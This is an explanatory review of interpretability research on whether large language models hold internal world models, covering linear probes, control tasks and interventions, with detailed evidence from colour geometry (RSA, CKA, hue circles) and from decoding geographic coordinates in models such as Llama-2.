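# Internal world models in large language models: the evidence from space and colour

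## What a world model would be, and how activations are read

A large language model is a neural network that learns by predicting text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and training adjusts its weights to improve these predictions. A text-only model receives no images or other sensory input. Yet researchers who examine the numbers such models compute while processing text have found arrangements that match things outside language, such as the positions of cities, the layout of a described scene and the similarities among colours. People disagree about whether these arrangements amount to an internal model of the world, partly because the evidence is hard to interpret and partly because they mean different things by "world model".

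The most literal example is a map. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran nearly 40,000 place names through Llama-2-70b, a Meta model trained only to predict text. They recorded the numbers that the network computed at its fiftieth layer and projected them onto two directions, which they had found by fitting to known coordinates. When they plotted places they had not used in the fitting, the result was a recognisable map of the world.

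Gurnee and Tegmark frame a choice between two hypotheses. A language model may learn a massive collection of correlations without a coherent model of the process that generates its data, or it may, in compressing that data, learn a compact and coherent model of the process. The first hypothesis resembles the "bag of heuristics" described in Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, which is a collection of many rules of thumb that each work in some situations but do not add up to a consistent whole. Both hypotheses can be partly true of the same network, since it might combine a partial model of some domain with unrelated rules of thumb.

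### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in layers. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; a common city name may be one token and a rare one several. The network looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and each layer then adds to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised the name "residual stream" for this running vector. The paper describes the stream as a channel that carries information between layers and does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back.

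A layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token's stream to another's, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each token's stream separately. Leaving out some rescaling, the stream after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output,

so the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus everything that the layers have added so far. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into scores for the next token.

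In most of the studies of places, the activations are snapshots of this stream, each a list of numbers for one token at one layer. In the Llama-2 family, the list has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, depending on model size. Gurnee and Tegmark take the snapshot at the last token of each place name because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at "Los" are computed without "Angeles".

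To find a concept such as latitude in the list, researchers usually look for a direction rather than a single entry. A direction is a set of weights, one for each entry, and projecting an activation onto it means multiplying each entry by its weight and adding up the products. Researchers look for directions because the individual entries have no special status. One could rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. Networks may also store more features than they have dimensions, in overlapping directions (superposition). The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that networks encode concepts along directions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find good support for a weak version, in which networks encode some concepts this way, and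 substantial evidence against the claim that they encode all concepts this way.

### Linear probes

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from activations while the language model itself stays fixed. For places, they stack the activations into a table A, with a row for each place and a column for each activation dimension, and put the true latitudes and longitudes into a table Y with two columns. A linear probe is then a table of weights W such that

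Y ≈ AW.

Each predicted coordinate is a weighted sum of activations. Gurnee and Tegmark choose the weights W by ridge regression, which minimises ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖². The first term penalises errors, and the second penalises large weights so that the probe is less likely to fit chance patterns in the training items. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose a network had only two activation dimensions and produced the following values for five cities. The activations are invented, but the coordinates are real, rounded to whole degrees, with west as negative.

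| City | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | True latitude, longitude | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 1.80 | 2.20 | 40, −4 | fitting |
| Berlin | 3.30 | 2.00 | 53, 13 | fitting |
| Warsaw | 3.65 | 1.55 | 52, 21 | fitting |
| Paris | 2.55 | 2.25 | 49, 2 | held out |
| Rome | 2.60 | 1.70 | 42, 12 | held out |

With λ at zero, the best fit to Madrid, Berlin and Warsaw is latitude = 10 × (activation 1 + activation 2) and longitude = 10 × (activation 1 − activation 2). Both coordinates are linearly decodable even though neither activation is a coordinate by itself. For the held-out cities, the probe predicts latitude 48 and longitude 3 for Paris, which is close. It predicts 43 and 9 for Rome, which is a point in the sea beside Corsica.

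The usual score is R², the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean).

On the two held-out cities, the score is 1 − 2/24.5, or about 0.92, for latitude and 1 − 10/50 = 0.80 for longitude. Guessing the average for every city would score 0, and a probe that does worse than that gets a negative score.

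The held-out cities matter because a probe can fit its training cities even when their latitudes are wrong. Suppose the three training latitudes are shuffled so that Madrid is given Warsaw's, Berlin is given Madrid's and Warsaw is given Berlin's. With two activation dimensions, the best weights miss these latitudes by about 5, 11 and 8 degrees. With a third dimension, a probe can in general fit them exactly, and real models have thousands of dimensions.

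In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) turned the shuffling into a standard check. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it, which a probe can do only by memorising each word's label. They compared the results with those for part-of-speech tagging, using activations from ELMo, an earlier language model. A linear probe reached 97.2% on tagging and 71.2% on the random labels. A probe with a hidden layer did about as well on tagging, at 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the random labels. Its high tagging score is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe could have learned almost any labelling. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes where they suffice.

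For geography, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, shuffled the coordinates among the places ten times, trained a probe on each shuffled set and reported

error reduction = 1 − (probe error) / (average control error).

If a probe misses by 3,000 kilometres on average and its shuffled counterpart by 6,000, the score is 0.5. The control measures something slightly different here than in Hewitt and Liang's experiment, where the test sentences mostly reused words from training, so memorising helped. A held-out city is a new name, and a probe trained on shuffled coordinates has learned no rule that applies to it, so the control mainly measures how large the error of an uninformed guess would be.

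None of this shows that the language model uses the information. Barez and colleagues say it is inappropriate to draw conclusions about use or mechanism from a probe. A low score also does not prove that the information is absent, since the network may encode it in a form that the probe cannot read.

### Interventions

To test whether a model uses the information a probe decodes, researchers intervene: they change the activations while the model runs and compare the output with a prediction of the effect. In the toy network, adding 0.5 to both of Rome's activations raises the decoded latitude from 43 to 53 and leaves the decoded longitude unchanged. If later layers use the same direction, the model's statements about Rome should shift towards those that fit a city as far north as Berlin. If the statements don't change, the probe may have found a direction that the rest of the network does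 not use.

Researchers can also remove a component or set it to zero (ablation), or copy part of the activation from one run into another (activation patching). Patching values from a sentence about Warsaw into a sentence about Rome would test whether the copied part is enough to transfer Warsaw's location.

A successful intervention is evidence that the altered activations influence the model's output, though it may reveal only a small part of the mechanism. A failed intervention is harder to interpret because transformers often hold the same information in several places, so a change at one layer can leave copies elsewhere intact.

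### Three meanings of "world model"

On the least demanding definition, a world model is a description of the world that can be decoded from a network's activations. *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) makes this precise. Some process turns the world into data, and the network turns the data into activations. The activations contain a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, maps them to a simplified description of the world that matches the one a person would get by looking at the world directly. For geography, that description is a pair of coordinates, so the probe's output has to match a place's surveyed latitude and longitude.

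Li and colleagues think this alone lets in trivial cases, so they add conditions. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input data, and "emergent" only if none could read it directly from the output. The "learned" condition is hard to meet for text, because counts of which words occur together may already contain a rough map.

A stronger definition requires that the system use the representation. Li and colleagues call such a world model "causal". Their example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. When the researchers held it at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they held it at one, the network wrote positive reviews. The neuron models one fact about the reviewer and controls one aspect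 of the output, but does little to determine the next character. Li and colleagues speculate that the most one can hope for in general-purpose systems is "local" models, which work on some subjects but not others.

The most demanding definition goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of reality and try out alternatives on it before acting. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly describes world models as "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work", which capture causes and yield predictions. To show how much this adds, she borrows a ranking of solar system models from Jacob Andreas of MIT. A look-up table of facts provides only the answers stored in it. A map of the planets also lets us work out which is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork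 model with moving planets, lets us predict where they will be tomorrow, and a gravitational simulator lets us predict how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were heavier. A set of decoded coordinates is at the level of the map. Gurnee and Tegmark likewise describe their spatial representations as ingredients of a world model and say they are not a dynamic causal model in their own right.

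Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by acting, has a formal version of the runnable model. *From Tokens to States* (2026) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution over states and a transition function that gives the probable next state for each state and action. Planning means applying that function repeatedly to simulate a course of events before committing to it. The same paper points out that every language model fits the definition if the state is the text so far, the action is the next token and the transition appends that token. This is formally correct, but the states are then strings of text, so fitting the definition doesn't show whether the network represents where Rome is. Such a definition can serve as a test only once someone specifies which world the states belong to.

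Companies now also use "world model" for products. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) applies the term to video generators and other systems. Those are whole systems built to produce an environment, whereas the dispute about language models concerns something inside a network that its builders did not put there.

### Why space and colour

Most probing studies have tested for properties that language itself defines, such as parts of speech, or for isolated facts, such as whether a given person is a writer. Liétard and colleagues chose geography because it lets researchers check a whole arrangement against known answers. Surveyors have measured the distances and directions between cities without relying on any text corpus, so researchers can test whether the relations among thousands of internal vectors match the relations among thousands of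 places.

Colour has the same advantage. Experiments on human vision have produced colour spaces, such as CIELAB, in which the distance between two colours approximates how different they look to people. Researchers can compare a model's internal vectors for "red", "orange" and "blue" with such a space. In both domains, a few continuous numbers specify a position, two for a place on the globe and three for a colour. Text probably provides more direct information about places, because writers often state where a town is, sometimes with coordinates, but seldom have reason to state how similar two colours look.

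### The kinds of evidence

The colour studies mostly compare the distances between colour words inside a model with the distances between the colours as people see them, to test whether the same pairs are close in both. The studies of real places go further and decode positions. They fit a simple function that predicts a place's position from the model's activations, then test it on places that were not used to fit it.

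A match of either sort could come straight from the training text. As a baseline, researchers repeat the analysis on word counts, or on static word embeddings, which are fixed vectors learned from those counts. This shows how much of the geometry is available without a transformer. Interventions test whether a model's output depends on the representation.

Nobody can list everything that a model trained on the whole internet ought to represent. Researchers have therefore trained small transformers on worlds that they know completely, such as a board game or the streets of a city, so that they can check whether the network has recovered the correct state and rules. Prompting tests whether a model's answers about directions, layouts and colours are accurate and consistent with one another, without reading or altering its activations. It measures what a system can do but doesn't show how the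 system does it. As Li and colleagues observe, a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a look-up table of move sequences, and few people would say that it had a model of the game.

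## Colour geometry in text-only models

Most studies of colour in language models compare the models with CIELAB, a colour space that the International Commission on Illumination introduced in 1976. It gives each colour three coordinates. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white; a* runs from green (negative) to red (positive); and b* runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). Under controlled conditions, people can just notice the difference between two colours about 2.3 apart. Large distances are less informative, because colours that already look entirely different, such as yellow and blue, would look little more different if they were further apart.

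### Comparing two spaces by their distances

A language model represents a colour word as hundreds or thousands of numbers, while CIELAB represents a colour as three, so the two cannot be compared entry by entry. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, instead ranks the pairs of colours by distance in each space and compares the two rankings.

As shown on a computer screen, red has the coordinates (53, 80, 67), orange (75, 24, 79), yellow (97, −22, 94) and blue (32, 79, −108). The distance from red to orange is √(22² + 56² + 12²), or about 61. The model distances below are invented. They place red, yellow and blue close together, as might happen if those words often appeared in the same lists.

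| Pair | CIELAB distance | Rank | Model distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| orange–yellow | 53 | 1 | 0.30 | 3 |
| red–orange | 61 | 2 | 0.40 | 5 |
| red–yellow | 114 | 3 | 0.20 | 1 |
| red–blue | 176 | 4 | 0.25 | 2 |
| orange–blue | 200 | 5 | 0.55 | 6 |
| yellow–blue | 235 | 6 | 0.35 | 4 |

With six pairs, there are 15 ways to set one pair against another. In nine of these comparisons, the two spaces agree on which pair is closer. In the other six they disagree: in CIELAB, for example, orange is closer to yellow than red is to blue, and in the invented model it is the other way round. Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, is

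τ = (agreements − disagreements) / comparisons = (9 − 6) / 15 = 0.2.

The score is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one reverses the other and about 0 when they are unrelated. RSA compares only the order, so it needs no fitting, and stretching either space evenly doesn't change the score.

### Eighteen colour words in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, took their colours from an earlier experiment in which 51 speakers of American English named 330 Munsell chips (standard colour samples). They kept the 18 most common terms, including red, turquoise and maroon, and calculated each term's position in CIELAB by averaging the chips that speakers had given that name. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, text-only transformers from 2018 to 2020 that were trained to restore missing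 words or spot replaced ones rather than predict the next word. They ran each colour word through the models by itself, in randomly chosen sentences, and in sentence templates that kept the context the same for every colour.

They also fitted a linear map from the models' vectors to CIELAB and scored it by selectivity, which is the map's R² minus the R² it reaches when the colours are randomly shuffled among the chips. Their baselines were the static word embedding fastText and three sets of vectors built from word-pair counts. The transformer figures here are for the templated sentences.

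| Source of the vectors | τ, best layer | τ, average over layers | Selectivity, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| ELECTRA | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| fastText | 0.23 | one vector only | 0.72 |
| Word-pair counts, best of three | 0.17 | one vector only | 0.72 |

In random sentences, the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA scored slightly higher, at 0.26 and 0.25. A τ of 0.24 means the two spaces give the same result in about 62 of 100 comparisons, compared with 50 by chance. The correlation lost its significance when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours, so it is real, but the match is coarse. In both BERT and CIELAB, the nearest neighbours of violet include purple, lavender, pink and orange, and the colours farthest from it include olive, black and grey. The order within such clusters was not consistent.

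These figures give little support to the claim that the transformers do markedly better than the baselines. On RSA, fastText matches ELECTRA's best layer and beats RoBERTa's, and it beats the layer average of all three models. Comparing best layers also favours the transformers, because each is scored on many layers and fastText is scored once. The highest correlation in the study, 0.33, comes from a single layer of RoBERTa when the input was colour words without a surrounding sentence. RoBERTa's average across layers in that condition was 0.02.

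On the linear map, the transformers lead by 0.04 to 0.06, which Abdou and colleagues take as support for using controlled contexts. However, the way the chips got their vectors weakens these scores as evidence. Eighteen words are too few to fit a map, so the researchers gave each chip the average of the vectors of the words people had used for it, weighted by how often they used each. If 30 speakers called a chip blue and 21 called it turquoise, its vector is 30/51 of "blue" plus 21/51 of "turquoise". The weights therefore already contain human judgements of the chip's colour. Eighteen vectors in a space of hundreds of dimensions are normally linearly independent, so a linear map can send each word to any colour and place every chip at the weighted average of its words' colours. This should work nearly as well with 18 random vectors. The shuffled control does not reveal the problem, because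 shuffling the colours also destroys the link between a chip's colour and its names.

This would explain why selectivity hardly depends on where the vectors come from, with every baseline and every model's best layer scoring between 0.70 and 0.78. Similarly, from the smallest to the largest of four smaller versions of BERT, the best rank correlation doubled from 0.08 to 0.16, while the best selectivity rose only from 0.729 to 0.740. RSA is the more informative of the two tests here, and the transformers have no clear lead on it.

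### Warm and cool colours

Warm colours such as red, orange and yellow matched CIELAB better than blues and greens did, across models and conditions. Abdou and colleagues connect this with research by Edward Gibson and colleagues, who found that speakers of many languages communicate warm colours more efficiently than cool ones. The objects people talk about tend to be warm-coloured, while backgrounds tend to be cool. Abdou and colleagues conjecture that this bias carries over into text and then into the models.

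Part of the difference may come from the breadth of the words. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) notes that a broad category such as green may take up much more of colour space than a narrow one such as yellow. If all speakers call two chips "green", the chips receive the same vector, so the linear map predicts the same colour for both, however different they look. Abdou and colleagues found worse predictions for chips that speakers named less consistently, but the correlation was only 0.12 to 0.17. Breadth cannot be the whole explanation, because the warm advantage also appears in the RSA scores, which use one point for each word.

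Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", also matched CIELAB less well, while those that modify many different nouns matched it better. Terms that appeared more often in sentences like "the banana is yellow" had no advantage, even though such sentences come closest to describing what a colour looks like. The information seems to come from ordinary descriptions rather than from explicit statements about an object's colour.

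Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, counted which colours occur together in small photographs and obtained an arrangement that roughly resembled both CIELAB and the arrangement in language models. They take this as a sign that models trained on different kinds of data converge on the same statistical representation of the world. The arrangements from photographs and text may have different causes, though, because neighbouring points in a photograph often belong to the same surface and so have similar colours, whereas writers need not mention similar colours together.

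### Colour names that people invent

The 18 terms are short, common words whose meanings people largely agree on. In *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro (2023) collected 953,522 colour names of up to five words, such as "red pine brown" and "mysterious skyscape", that visitors to a website had made up. They scored each name for how subjective and how concrete it was, then measured alignment in BERT, RoBERTa and T5, another text-only transformer. Alignment was low overall and fell as the names became more subjective. FastText was again a strong baseline.

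About 43% of the names contain an ordinary colour word. For BERT, these names had a regression score of 0.401, only slightly above the 0.381 for the rest. A shared theme helped more. Among yellows, names about the sun scored 0.81 and names about bananas 0.74, but the score fell to 0.45 when the researchers pooled both with names about taxis.

Loyola and colleagues suggest that a model may need grounding, some connection between its words and the things they refer to, to handle such names. The decline does not establish this. A sighted reader could not place a colour called "mysterious skyscape" with much confidence either, so some of the decline must come from the names themselves. Separating the two causes would require asking people to pick colours for the same names and comparing their errors with the model's.

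### Newer models, layer by layer

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo have since extended their work to larger models and ten languages. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) covers six models from 2023 and 2024. Five are text-only: two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The sixth, PaliGemma 2, also takes images. The main dataset has 8,521 colour descriptions, mostly plain ones such as "dark green", and 4,677 of them are in English. For each description, the researchers averaged the activations of all its tokens at each layer.

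They scored the match with CIELAB by centred kernel alignment (CKA). This starts from two tables of pairwise similarities, one for the model and one for CIELAB. Centring subtracts each table's row and column averages and adds back its overall average. With K and L as the centred tables,

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where the sums run over all entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. Unlike the rank correlation above, CKA takes the sizes of the similarities into account.

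CKA values are hard to interpret without the number of items. Loyola and colleagues' method of converting distances to similarities gives the four colours in the earlier table a CKA of 0.72, although their rank correlation is only 0.2. About two-thirds of the CKA numerator comes from the four entries that compare a colour with itself. With thousands of items, such entries are a tiny part of the similarity table, so a large dataset tends to score lower than a small one even if the model is equally good at both.

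The researchers noticed this when a set of 122 Munsell chips scored higher than their much larger sets of descriptions. They then drew five random samples of 122 English descriptions each, and most of the gap disappeared. The first three columns of figures below come from these matched samples. The last two split the English descriptions by whether they contain a basic colour term, such as "red" or "grey".

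| Model | Peak CKA | Layer of peak | CKA at final layer | Peak with a basic term | Peak without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.26 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.25 | 4.4 on average | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Loyola and colleagues conclude that alignment with human colour vision is weak and transient, peaking in the intermediate layers and collapsing towards the output. Alignment falls in every model, by about 80% on the full sets of descriptions and by a third to two-thirds on the matched samples.

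The claim about intermediate layers fits the paper's figures poorly. The match with CIELAB peaks at layer 0 in three of the five models and at layer 1 in a fourth. Layer 0 holds the tokens' starting vectors, before any attention. The average of these vectors for "dark green" is the same whatever the sentence, so it is much like a static word embedding. For Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the match on this measure is already present in these starting vectors, and the transformer's layers only reduce it.

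The advantage of basic colour terms may also have a simple cause. "Light green" and "dark green" share a token, so their averages at layer 0 must be alike, and the two colours are also fairly close in CIELAB. "Dull teal" and "shark skin" share no token. A model could therefore score well on descriptions with basic terms because descriptions that share a word tend to name similar colours. The researchers instead suggest that basic terms evoke established categories that correspond to regions of colour space. Keeping only one description for each colour term would remove the repeated words and help to show how much of the advantage these categories could explain.

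The models' representations of colour descriptions were more similar across languages than they were to CIELAB in any language. Loyola and colleagues compared descriptions of matching colours in different languages and found an average CKA of 0.56 to 0.71 at layer 0, depending on the model, and 0.29 to 0.56 at the final layer. They infer that models learn a geometry of colour language, partly shared across languages, rather than a geometry of colour perception. The contrast is suggestive, but small samples push CKA up, and some of the matched sets must be small because the dataset has only 164 descriptions in Portuguese and 200 in Russian.

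### Why a probe can succeed where the whole space does not match

Colour is easy to decode in the same models. Loyola and colleagues trained linear probes to tell warm colours from cool ones and reached 96.7% accuracy with Mistral, 95.0% with Llama and 90.8% with Qwen, against 50% for guessing. The task is simple, since a list of warm and cool colour words would also get most plain descriptions right. Still, the probes' near-perfect accuracy needs explaining, given that CKA is about 0.2.

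CKA can be low even when a probe decodes a colour property perfectly, because a probe can use a single direction in the activations while CKA depends on all of them. Suppose one direction records exactly whether a colour is warm or cool, and 99 other directions, independent of it and equally variable, record such things as the description's length and grammar. A probe that uses the colour direction is always right, but linear CKA between the full activations and the warm–cool label is 1/√100, or 0.1. It would be lower still if the other directions varied more than the colour direction. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that linear CKA weights each direction by how much of the variance it carries. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey and Lipshutz, 2024)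 shows that CKA amounts to an average over many decoding tasks, of which warm against cool would be one.

Colour may well occupy a small subspace of this kind. In the study of 18 colour words, Abdou and colleagues found that about 10 dimensions of a model's vectors explained 40% of the variance in the chips' CIELAB coordinates, and 30 to 40 dimensions explained about 70%. The results for invented colour names are consistent with this. In BERT, a linear map predicted colours almost as well from names without a colour word as from names with one, whereas in the newer models CKA was about four times as high for names that included a basic term. The datasets and models differ, so the comparison is loose, but one would expect these results if names without a colour word still carried colour information and the rest of the vector obscured it in the CKA measurements.

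The late decline in CKA could also occur without any loss of colour information. Loyola and colleagues report that CKA falls together with the effective rank of the activations, which measures how evenly their variance is spread over different directions. When a few directions dominate a layer, they also dominate the similarities that CKA compares, so colour affects those similarities less even if a probe can still decode it. Probe accuracy does drop in the later layers, so some colour information probably also becomes harder to decode. CKA alone cannot show how much each cause contributes to the decline.

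The researchers argue that alignment with CIELAB predicts how useful a layer is for colour tasks, but their evidence is thin. They say that Mistral reached its 96.7% at layer 6, where alignment peaks, yet in their matched English samples its alignment peaks at layer 0. Alignment also peaks at layer 0 in Llama and Qwen, whose probes did best at layers 4 and 2 respectively. The headline correlation between alignment and accuracy is 0.70, for Llama on a set of invented colour names, with a p-value of 0.035, which implies that it rests on about nine layers. It is one of 120 correlations they calculated, of which 15 (12.5%) were significant. That is more than the six or so expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold, but the tests overlap heavily, since they reuse the same layers and measure alignment in four related ways.

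### The hue circle

Hues form a circle, running from red through yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (Singh and Chopra, 2026) found such a circle in the text-only model Llama-3-8B. Singh and Chopra gave the model short prompts that contained a colour's hex code, such as #9B081A, and compared the distances between the colours' last-token activations with human similarity judgements. Unlike the match for colour names, this match was weak in the first layers, peaked in the early-middle layers and then faded. Two other models showed the same pattern, and in a fourth, Qwen-3-4B, the match briefly recovered in the later layers before declining again.

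The prompts probably explain the difference from the previous results. A hex code gives the red, green and blue levels of a screen colour on a scale from 0 to 255, so #9B081A means 155 red, 8 green and 26 blue. At layer 0, the last token holds at most the end of the code, so the model has to combine the pieces before any geometry of whole colours can appear. With "dark green", the colour word is in the input from the beginning. Using the last token may matter too, since Loyola and colleagues found that measure unstable. It gave almost no alignment for Mistral and a higher peak than averaging did for Llama.

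The hex circle is therefore better evidence of computation inside the network than the colour names are, but weaker evidence that the model learned from text how colours look, because a hex code already contains the colour's coordinates. A short formula converts these coordinates into a hue, so the circle probably fails the condition that Li and colleagues set for a "learned" world model. Circles also appear for weekdays and months, and Singh and Chopra cite an argument that these circles arise from symmetries in how words occur together.

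Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, also have a hue circle. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, 2026) showed three such models pictures of simple shapes in 100 hues, spaced evenly around the HSV colour wheel. They averaged the activations for each hue, and the averages formed a closed but uneven loop, with the greens bunched together. The arrangement was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 between their tables of similarities between hues.

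Savietto and colleagues read the bunching as a sign that language has distorted the models' representation of colour, moving the hues people call "green" closer together. Part of the bunching may instead reflect accurate perception, because equal steps on the HSV wheel don't look equal to people. Red and yellow are 60 degrees apart on the wheel and 114 units apart in CIELAB, but two bright greens at 90 and 150 degrees, also 60 degrees apart, differ by only about 40 units. A model that matched human vision perfectly would bunch these greens too. The researchers also found that distances within the loop predict a model's confidence in colour comparisons better than distances on the wheel, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.84 against 0.60 to 0.66. This shows that the loop's differences from HSV matter to the output. Showing that language is responsible would require a comparison with CIELAB, and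 the researchers themselves leave the origin of the structure open.

### What decoding colour cannot show

RSA and CKA compare the relations within one space to those within another, and these relations stay the same if either space is rotated or reflected. Even if the vectors for the colour words formed a perfect circle, the circle alone would not connect the point for "red" to the light that ripe tomatoes reflect. The researcher connects them by pairing the word with the coordinates of red chips. A linear probe has the same limit, since the researcher fits it to CIELAB values that the model never received. Even a perfect score would show only that the vectors for colour words are related to one another as colours are.

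Such relations can be learned without sight: Abdou and colleagues cite studies in which people blind from birth had a striking understanding of which colours are similar. Visual training also seems to make little difference to the scores. In preliminary tests, VisualBERT and VideoBERT, two early models trained with images or video, had much the same results as the text-only models. How closely a model matches CIELAB is therefore poor evidence for or against its having anything like visual experience. Singh and Chopra likewise warn against taking their circles as evidence of human-like perception.

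None of these studies of text-only models changed the activations to test whether the model uses the colour information. Savietto and colleagues did so with their vision-language models. They showed the models photographs of coloured objects, replaced the direction for the true colour in the activations with the direction for another colour, and asked for the object's colour. With directions computed by averaging activations, the models named the new colour in 85% to 96% of trials. With directions from probes trained to detect each colour, one model did so in 61% of trials and the other two in less than 4%.

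## Maps of real places in model activations

Two years before the Llama-2 map, Liétard and colleagues looked for geographic information in much smaller models and found only a little. They tested GPT-2 and two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, none with more than about 345 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They put the names of 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants into simple sentences such as "He lives in X" and averaged the activations of the last four layers.

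A linear probe on the larger BERT placed cities an average of 3,077 kilometres from their true locations, roughly the distance from Madrid to Helsinki. For GPT-2, the average error was 4,498 kilometres. Probes trained on shuffled coordinates were off by about 6,900 kilometres, so the activations did contain some geographic information. Liétard and colleagues call this information limited, usually enough to find the right continent but not much more. Word2Vec, a static word embedding, did about as well as the transformers.

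The probes did better on relations between neighbours. Given two countries, a probe correctly classified whether they share a border 81% to 87% of the time, compared with about 51% with shuffled answers. In every model, cities in the same country also had more similar activations than cities in different countries. But a model could group cities by country, and countries with their neighbours, without having anything like a map. This possibility also makes the later, much more accurate results harder to interpret.

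### The Llama-2 maps

Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the earlier result to the small size of the models, the largest of which had about 1/200 as many parameters as Llama-2-70b. They also used many more places. Their world list contains 39,585 towns, natural features and structures whose English Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. A second list has 29,997 places in the United States, including counties, colleges and postcode areas, and a third has 19,838 places in New York City, such as schools, churches and bridges.

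They fitted ridge probes to the last-token activations of Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They also tried nonlinear probes, small networks with 256 hidden units. The table gives R² on held-out places, at a layer 60% of the way through each model.

| Model | World, linear | World, nonlinear | USA, linear | USA, nonlinear | New York, linear | New York, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
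| Llama-2-7b | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.219 | 0.204 |
| Llama-2-13b | 0.896 | 0.916 | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.237 | 0.230 |
| Llama-2-70b | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.359 | 0.312 |

Dates gave broadly similar results: probes could also recover when historical figures died and when songs and films came out.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) replicated the world probe for Llama-2-7b and obtained an R² of 0.87, close to the published 0.88. On about 6,000 held-out places, half of the predictions fell within 760 kilometres of the true position, a little more than the distance from Munich to Rome. This is accurate enough to draw a recognisable map of the world, but not of a small country.

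The nonlinear probes gained at most 0.02 on the world and US lists and did worse on New York. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the model represents space linearly, or at least that positions are linearly decodable. The comparison better supports the weaker claim, because a linear probe can also produce coordinates from features that are not themselves coordinates.

Accuracy rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. This suggests that the network assembles the location information as it processes a name, rather than taking it directly from the starting vectors. Prompting the model for the latitude and longitude, or adding that a place was in the United States, hardly changed the scores. Writing the names in capitals lowered the scores, and putting ten random tokens before each name lowered them further. The model's representation of a place's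 location evidently depends on the surrounding text, even when that text is unrelated.

### Model size and uneven accuracy

Gurnee and Tegmark also tested Pythia, a family of open models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Larger models did better in both families, but the Llama-2 models far outperformed Pythia. The researchers suspect the gap is due to the training data, which was 2 trillion tokens for Llama-2 and 300 billion for Pythia.

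Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, extended the comparison to many smaller models, using the same world list and the question "Where is X in the world?" Accuracy improved consistently with size, and even tiny models yielded a rough map. Size isn't the only thing that affects accuracy, since BERT-large, with 336 million parameters, did as well as a Pythia model three times its size. Part of the weakness that Liétard and colleagues found may come from fitting their probes to fewer than 3,000 cities.

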